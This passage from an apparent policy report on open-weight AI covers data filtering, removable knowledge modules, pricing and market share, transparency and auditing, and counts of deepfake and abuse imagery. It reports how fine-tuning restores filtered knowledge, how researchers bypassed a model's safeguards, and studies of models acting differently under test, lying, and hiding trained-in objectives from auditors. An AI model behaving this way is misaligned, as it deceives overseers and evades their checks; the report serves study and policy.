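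They also question whether the resistance would cost an attacker much money or take much time. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Gathering suitable training material could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big.

Filtering has proved less durable in specialised biological models, whose developers typically publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but barely affected their performance on other proteins. The effect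 was strongest for viruses that infect humans and grew with model size.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 for the largest models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that models recovered excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, and that the filtered models already contained some of the relevant information. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish their weights, so these results matter for release decisions.

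The subject matter may partly explain the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. A protein model trained on millions of other proteins has already learned much of what it needs for viral ones, whereas a language model may have to learn a whole field of connected ideas. But the experiments used different models and measured different things, so the durability of their safeguards can't be compared directly.

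Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a field that a developer can separate from others. It has done little to prevent simpler behaviour such as toxic language. Hacking is also hard to filter out, because a model trained to defend software learns a good deal about attacking it.

### Knowledge in removable modules

A filtered model lacks the same knowledge for every user, including a laboratory working on vaccines. Anthropic therefore calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A developer that wanted to offer versions with and without advanced virology would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an alternative that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

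A method called GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons to each layer of the model, with a separate module for each sensitive subject. When the model is trained on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training changes mainly the module. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of what the model learned about virology.

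In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Each sensitive subject made up about 0.25% of the data. Deleting the module for a subject reduced the model's ability in it nearly as much as leaving that subject out of the training data. The reduction held up well against malicious fine-tuning, whereas a method that tried to erase knowledge after training left most of it recoverable.

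Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects from a single training run. GRAM also performed better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. In that test, an ordinary filter treated unlabelled virology as general text, while GRAM still directed much of the learning into the right module.

For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded the complete model would also get those modules. The developer could keep the complete model for vetted users. A model without its virology module could presumably still use virology papers that someone gave it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could.

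The research is at an early stage. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed. The tests measured how well models predicted specialised text, not how much they could help with an attack. Deleting a module had a greater relative effect in larger models, but they still retained more knowledge of the deleted subject than smaller ones. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

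### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern what happens during and after release. For example, a developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers while watching for misuse. But outsiders can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data between the two parts slows the model down. Encrypting the model would avoid exposing its weights, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

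Researchers also have trouble tracking a model once it is public. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes like compressing the model or merging it with another can make the mark undetectable. Researchers can often use statistical tests to determine whether one model descends from another, but testing every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on merged models.

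Companies have limited reason to invest in solving these problems, since enough effort will defeat any safeguard they build. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, five of them in a paragraph or less. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also published separate safety filters to run alongside their models.

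## Use, prices and competition

The signatories of the July 2026 letter and other supporters expect open weights to spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from controlling its price. Price lists, usage records and a congressional investigation now provide evidence on both points. Most of it concerns businesses that build AI into their own products, with much less about the public.

### Many sellers of one model

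The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price. An open model can have many sellers, because any company with suitable servers can run a copy for customers if the licence allows it. Hosts include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

Suppose a host of an open model spends $0.20 on computing for every million tokens and charges $1. A competitor can offer the same model for $0.80, and customers can switch without testing a new model or rewriting their instructions. Hosts can keep undercutting one another until the price is little more than $0.20. Closed models compete less directly because they behave differently, so a customer who switches has to check that everything still works.

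Customers can also run an open model themselves, but this saves money only if they use it heavily. If a server costs $20 an hour and can process 100 million tokens in that time, a company that uses all of that capacity pays $0.20 per million tokens, while one that uses a tenth of it pays $2. Small customers will therefore usually find a host cheaper, while large ones can threaten to leave if hosts raise their prices.

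None of this pays for training, because the host gets the weights for free. The closer the host's price comes to the cost of computing, the less money there is to share with the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires anyone who sells inference to have a commercial agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot a way to claim a share, but it also weakens the competition that keeps prices low.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes two advantages of open models, low price and adaptability. A business that earns θ from each unit of use and pays a fee of w keeps θ − w. Competition among hosts reduces w, whereas access to the weights reduces the cost of adapting the model to the business. A model can have one advantage without the other, since a developer could publish weights under an expensive licence or sell a closed model very cheaply.

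### How much cheaper open models are

In 2024, open models were hard to install, and most of their users had technical skills. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) nevertheless predicted that specialist hosts would make open models cheaper than closed ones, and by 2025 they were.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) summarises an economic study of OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, although open models reached about 90% of their performance. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Closed models were therefore about eight times as expensive, although the paper gives the ratio as six. The study estimated that moving usage to open models would be worth about $25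 billion a year to the global AI economy.

Part of that sum would be a transfer from the developers of closed models to their customers. Not every customer could switch, because a model with 90% of the performance may be good enough to sort customers' messages but not to find a subtle fault in a program. At the 2025 prices, a company that sent four fifths of its tokens to open models and the rest to closed ones would pay $0.56 per million, 70% less than with closed models alone. It would also have to redo its connections to other software, its prompts and its in-house tests, because companies tune these to a particular model's behaviour.

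More recent comparisons give larger ratios. In June 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a ratio of 14. But V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Fable 5. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Uren (2026) points out in Lawfare that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines.

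A price per token can also mislead because some models need more tokens than others for the same job. AISI avoided this problem in its hacking tests by comparing the cost of tasks that both models had solved. The saving depended heavily on which models were compared. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) looked for the models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Most of the cheap and mid-priced ones were open, but closed models made the fewest errors. Customers with the hardest tasks therefore had less to gain from competition among hosts, and this still seems true. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47.

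### What the usage figures count

OpenRouter's customers have moved towards open models, particularly Chinese ones, since the 2025 study, according to figures from the Manhattan Institute, Uren, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Period | Models counted | Users counted | Share of OpenRouter use | Source |
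|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open models | All | 1.2% | Manhattan Institute |
| Peaks in 2025 | Chinese open models | All | Nearly 30% | Manhattan Institute |
| April 2026 | Models from Chinese developers | All | More than 45% | Manhattan Institute |
| First week of July 2026 | Chinese models | US companies | 63% | eWeek |
| August 2026 | Open models, mostly Chinese | US users | 60% | Uren |
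| 7–13 September 2026 | Chinese models | All | 48% | Yicai Global |

The 63% for July and the 60% for August measure different things, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. In the September week, American models had 17% of the tokens, which leaves about a third that Yicai Global attributes to neither country.

OpenRouter also attracts an unusual group of customers: developers who want to compare models and can switch easily. It does not record what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its figures could exaggerate the popularity of open models. But it also misses every open model that runs on private machines. The House committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason, though nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

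Token shares also make cheap models look commercially more important than they are. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, but if they still cost eight times as much as the rest, they would have collected about 70% of the money. Their usage was also still rising, so open models did not simply take work away from them. Some of the growth in open-model use probably came from tasks that nobody would have paid to have a closed model do. That growth is better evidence that open weights spread benefits than that they reduce the power of the leading companies.

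American services had a much stronger position among the general public, at least until recently. RAND (2026) found that visits to the websites of major language models rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when about 93% of visits were to American services. These counts exclude requests from other companies' software, which is the kind OpenRouter's customers make.

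Downloads are even harder to interpret, because one person may download a file repeatedly and never use it, while a host can download it once and serve millions of people. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Derivatives are better evidence that someone has worked with a model. Hugging Face had 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta.

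Competition has also increased among the developers of open models. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that DeepSeek dominated the use of such models in December 2024, but that no single model had more than a 25% share by late 2025. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish their weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

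### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

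All three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open models compete well on each. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open ones. DoorDash said its precautions include checking that nobody has altered the model's files and treating the model's output as untrusted. DoorDash also signed a letter in favour of open weights that Microsoft (2026) published, as did CoreWeave and Baseten, which earn money by running models for others.

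Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The open weights helped the young company enter the market with its own model without first training one from scratch, but it did not stay independent. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 at a value of $60 billion. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that SpaceX develops the Grok models, and that Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

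*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees sent their first letters to two firms over their use of Chinese models. Because the committees chose the firms for using these models, the cases are good evidence of why companies adopt open models but no evidence of how many do. The cases also don't show whether anyone else benefits, since Airbnb will pass savings on to its guests only if it has to compete for them.

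### Computing, data and distribution

Users of open models still need processors to run the published weights. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A customer who replaces a closed model with an open one may still pay the same cloud company, since Amazon and Microsoft also host open models.

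The same companies can also keep control of data and distribution. Outsiders without the training data cannot rebuild an open model, so they depend on its developer for the next generation. Judging by RAND's figures, the public uses AI mainly through a few popular services, and a cheaper open model does not by itself attract those users. A company that already has the users can adopt the open model itself and keep the savings.

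These objections narrow the case for open weights but do not defeat it. A customer who rents processors from Amazon can move an open model to another cloud or another country, which limits what Amazon can charge. Smaller models also need much less computing power. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thinks Europe should concentrate on smaller models and questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of racing the US.

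Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects open models to bring wide economic benefits, though he worries about losing control of them. In *Import AI 465*, he predicts that models like Kimi K3 will drive "a boom in entrepreneurship" and give more "sovereign intelligence" to anyone able to run them. Many people, however, cannot run the largest models. On present evidence, open weights have increased competition in running and adapting models but have done much less to help newcomers train a leading model from scratch.

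### Dependence on Chinese developers

American companies looking for alternatives to a few domestic suppliers have found them mostly in China. Even the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to DoorDash in July 2026 that open models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". But the committee's November report compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The committees think models would be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

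The committees also see the low prices as part of a plan. They say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery told Smalley that the aim is to kill competition. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks and thinks the greater danger is that Chinese models are good enough and far cheaper. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish American alternatives, but he considers them weaker.

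Subsidies can explain a low price on a Chinese developer's own service. An American host also benefits from training that somebody else has subsidised, but it has to pay for its own computing, so subsidies do not directly explain a low price there.

A company that sells at a loss to drive out its rivals normally recovers the money by raising prices later. Publishing a model's weights makes this difficult. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so hosts can keep selling access to it whatever Z.ai charges for newer models. But the old version will gradually fall behind, and a developer can attach stricter terms to the next one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The committees say that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

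The US government could also interrupt the supply. Tom's Hardware reports that US limits on rented chips and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind American ones, and that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases. American users' access to future versions therefore depends on decisions by both the Chinese and US governments, though neither can take away the copies users already have.

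### The withdrawal of June 2026

Customers of closed models discovered a more immediate supply risk on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the US and those it employed, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed. Its other models remained available.

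The US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. A group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

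The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but it changed how foreign governments and companies thought about their suppliers. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model nobody could withdraw. The company's shares rose more than 30% in a day. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) quotes the security executive Alex Stamos, who said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open models.

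The episode supports the case for open models as insurance against losing access. A hospital with its own copy and processors can keep working through such an order, though with a less capable model than Fable 5. A customer who relies on a host has less protection because a government can also give orders to hosts, but the customer can at least look for another host abroad. The episode does not explain the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which had overtaken American ones by early May, according to Yicai Global.

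The evidence against Fable 5 appears to have been thin, and Anthropic says the order disrupted a great many people for little benefit. But if the researchers had found a way to get truly dangerous help from the model, the same order would have stopped Anthropic from providing it that evening. No order could cut off such help from copies of an open model.

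## What open weights make transparent

Supporters of open weights also expect them to make AI more transparent. "Transparency" can mean three things, and publishing a model's weights fully provides only one of them.

| What outsiders want | An example | Do published weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Does it give worse medical advice in Hausa than in English? | Yes, to anyone with the skill and hardware |
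| Knowledge of how the developer made it | Which books did the developer train it on? | Very little |
| Knowledge of how people use it | How many people ask it for medical advice? | No, and the developer cannot count the users of downloaded copies either |

Kapoor and colleagues add that access makes scrutiny possible without guaranteeing that anyone carries it out.

### Research that needs the weights

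*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open models such as Llama and Mistral. In 258 of them (242 without duplicates), the researchers needed the weights. The review compared these with 137 papers that used closed models and sorted the uses into eight types.

Five types of research are possible only with weights: training a model further on general text, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it in other ways, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings mostly require weights too, because developers of closed models offer only limited versions of these. Prompting (sending inputs and studying the outputs) works with any model, and was almost the only method used in the papers on closed models. Miller and colleagues looked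 for papers that needed weights, so their sample does not show what share of all research needs them.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's reply is a lie.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts that resembled ordinary use with prompts that hinted at a test. Probes found a difference between the two in the models' hidden states. The difference grew with model size in a regular way across several families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, so researchers may be able to forecast it for larger models. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, its test results will be misleading. The probes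 do not show that the difference in hidden states changes a model's behaviour.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much hidden states help in detecting lies. It used transcripts from four open models that had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A lie-detection probe's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 50%. Probes without hidden states scored 90% after training on 3,000 transcripts. Probes with hidden states from one layer scored 92% after training on 100 transcripts and 98% after 3,000. Adding more layers improved the scores very little.

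When these probes were tested on other kinds of lie, their average score fell from 99% to 67%, even with all the layers and transcripts. On one kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Access to the weights therefore helped a great deal with a familiar kind of lie but did not produce a general lie detector.

Published weights also let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, even after its developer has retired it. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) mostly uses open-weight models (22 of 25), partly because developers can change a closed model without telling anyone. Researchers who keep the weights still need to record their prompts and software settings to repeat an experiment.

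Outsiders can also audit an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent to test V4 Pro, and its results were less favorable than DeepSeek's own. Much of that work needed only prompting, but a tester with a copy of the weights does not depend on an account that the developer can close.

There are far more open models than auditors can examine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that violate the platforms' rules. Testing what a model could do after fine-tuning takes much more computing power than prompting it.

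### Weights alone and fully open releases

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the final weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers of open models release much less.

Training data and checkpoints, when released with the weights, let researchers investigate the causes of a model's behavior. Suppose a model refers to nurses as women 90% of the time. Anyone with the weights can measure this, but only someone with the training data can check how often the texts do the same. If the rate in the texts is also 90%, the model has reproduced their bias, and if it is 70%, the model has amplified it. Checkpoints saved during training can show when the bias appeared.

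Training data also help people interpret test scores, because a model may do well on a test if its training data included the answers. Leaked answers are one possible reason DeepSeek V4 Pro came closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on a private one. If outsiders had DeepSeek's training data, they could search for the answers, as they can with OLMo's.

Results from OLMo may not apply to models trained on different data or at a larger scale. Even a fully open release doesn't reveal what people do with the model.

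### What developers disclose

The most detailed survey of these disclosures is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They then resolved their differences and let the companies respond. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

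Three groups of questions correspond roughly to the three kinds of transparency.

| Company | Flagship's weights | Information about the model | Properties of the training data | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (each) | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Writer | Closed | 75% | 40% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% | 60% |
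| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five developers of open models did well on disclosing information about the model, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed nothing about their training data except the amount. Writer, which keeps its flagship model closed, disclosed more than these three about both data and usage.

Developers of open models scored higher on transparency overall than developers of closed models, but mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The three best-known developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average of about 35 for the eight developers of closed models.

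The average for all companies had been 58 the year before, but Wan and colleagues had replaced or changed most of the questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into its report, and a company can score well by fully documenting a dangerous model.

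Only four of the 13 companies had tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were not among them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks particular to open ones, and they propose new evaluation criteria. They reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met the criteria they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

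Researchers at RAND proposed these criteria, so a developer that fails them has not broken an accepted standard. Some developers may also have run tests that they did not report. The result fits the earlier review of ten model families by Stephen Casper and others, which found little reporting of safety work, but Casper worked on both studies.

Users usually learn about an open model from its model card, the documentation that accompanies the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The study searched each card for safety-related words and recorded whether it mentioned a licence and rules on acceptable use.

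Almost all the models (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-related fields. But Chae and colleagues found that many cards included only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without details of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. Cards also often omit which other models produced training data or feedback for the new one, so users can't tell where its refusals or errors might have come from.

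The researchers counted only 21.2% of the models as having a use policy. They excluded Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the figure, to about 40%, but a policy is unlikely to influence users who never see it.

A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered these subjects. Demand from users has therefore not led to better documentation. Chae and colleagues want a standard card that lists a model's ancestors, describes its safety tests and states how its safeguards fail. They acknowledge that developers may still choose what to reveal, so they also suggest outside audits. Auditors with the weights can check claims about how a model behaves, but usually not claims about its training data.

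### What happens to knowledge of use

Publishing a model's weights lets more people inspect it, but it also means that nobody can see or stop all of its use. Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer controls or has approved, so somebody could examine a record of it. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of one million conversations with Claude. The developer of an open model could analyze conversations on its own service, but not those with copies running on other people's machines.

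This also makes harm harder to investigate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers cannot trace misuse of a downloaded model to its source. Watermarks do not solve this, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. UK AISI's research goals include finding ways to identify and trace open models "in the wild".

The public can't see how closed models are used either. No company in the index published detailed usage figures for its flagship model. A closed model's developer sees only the requests and replies, not what customers do with them. But a government can order the developer to hand over its records, whereas nobody has a full set of records for an open model. That lack of records also lets a hospital running an open model keep its patients' data private.

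### Vetted access to closed models

A developer can give selected researchers more access to a closed model while still monitoring everyone else's use. The access they need depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a small classifier treated two groups differently, and found that its outputs contained most of the information needed to tell. Additional queries helped more than internal access did. For the familiar kind of lie, one layer's hidden states provided nearly all the benefit, and a developer could supply those without sharing the weights.

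Harder investigations may need more than published weights. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for an objective deliberately trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model requests did not. Published weights alone would still have left the second team without the training data.

Vetted access can therefore reveal more than an open release if the developer also shares training data and usage records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from prompting with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes ways to protect trade secrets, such as isolated computer systems for sensitive material and staff who take no part in competitive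 decisions.

Outside evaluators usually get much less. Most can only query the model and read its outputs, and they often have days rather than weeks. Five of the 13 companies in the index explained how outside researchers could use their models for free. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many people had it. Miller and colleagues think companies could offer much more through their interfaces, but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

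The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much control a developer can have over outside scrutiny. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions "except where explicitly noted". OpenAI may not have abused its power, but readers must take the investigators' word for this, and nobody else can repeat the work.

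Auditors may also have to trust that the answers they receive are genuine. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that secretly replaced a classifier's response with its response to a different input. A probe using only the final predictions detected this no better than chance. Access to the model's internals improved detection but left it far from certain. Someone who runs published weights can produce the responses independently, although the developer's own service might use a different version of the model.

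Vetted access works best for a defined investigation by a few people. It is a poor substitute for open weights when researchers want to compress a model, combine it with another or follow up an unexpected result without asking for permission again. A law could take some decisions away from the developer, for example by guaranteeing auditors a minimum amount of time or letting them publish without the developer's approval. The developer would also have to preserve the model after retiring it so that the auditors' results stay reproducible.

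## Recorded misuse and defensive use

Nobody can monitor how people use downloaded models, so evidence of misuse comes from sources such as forums, download sites and the logs of hacked companies. Evidence is most plentiful for sexual images, because researchers can count them and can often use software to identify the model that probably made them.

### Sexual images of real people

People who want images of a particular person often share fine-tuned variants of open image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of the open models Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those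 depicted women.

Hawkins and colleagues relied on names, tags and descriptions and generated no images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that a variant was meant for making them. The download figures don't measure how many images people made.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 49,874 images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. About 56% depicted non-celebrities, though the software that classified them was only 88% accurate in a small test.

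A commercial detector then estimated which model had made each item. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux, and 67% of the videos to Alibaba's open model Wan. Cui and colleagues excluded partly altered photographs because the detector often classified them as real. The figures cover one board that exists largely for this purpose, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all such images that open models produce.

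The study also shows how hard it is to withdraw a model. Users of the board shared links to 1,451 sexual variants, nearly all through one archive. Civitai or Hugging Face had at some point lost or removed 63% of the archive's variants, but people could still download them. In May 2025, Civitai banned variants made to imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

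Developers have more influence before release. Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained that the model was bad at producing it. The company then appears to have resumed training on such material. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual content, they got 128 results for Stable Diffusion 2, at least 179,000 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for the later SDXL. The difference is so large that the filtering probably mattered, though Stable Diffusion 2 may also have been unpopular for other reasons, and the searches did not separate images of real people from other pornography.

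### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of AI-made material. Its analysts may lawfully view the images, unlike most researchers. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, and Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number of still images for the first half of 2026. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

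| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January–June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the figures |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. The six-month figure for images in 2026 drew attention because it exceeded the total for all of 2025. It was slightly below the 2024 total, but at that pace 2026 would end far above either year.

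The Internet Watch Foundation cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. Recognising the material is also getting harder. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) explains that analysts label an image as AI-made based on signs such as obvious mistakes, so they may mistake more AI output for photographs as generators improve.

The foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders making this material. On some dark web forums, its analysts saw users warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned people who used such services. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models for making abuse images, including some that produced likenesses of known victims. This is good evidence about offenders who care a lot about anonymity,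 but less careful offenders may behave differently.

Children are reporting more suspected fake nude or sexual images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children usually can't know which tool someone used, or even whether it was AI, so these reports are evidence of harm but don't show how much of it involved open models.

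Closed models can cause the same harm. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of others. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 an hour, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The estimate is far higher than the number the 4chan study found in 41 days, but it covers a whole service and includes milder images.

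*Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (The Independent, 2026) reported in January that X would stop Grok from editing pictures of people in revealing clothes and would block similar images of real people where they are illegal. X acted only after a public outcry, and campaigners wanted safeguards before release. But because Grok is closed, X could change it for every user at once.

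### Cyberattacks, fraud and biology

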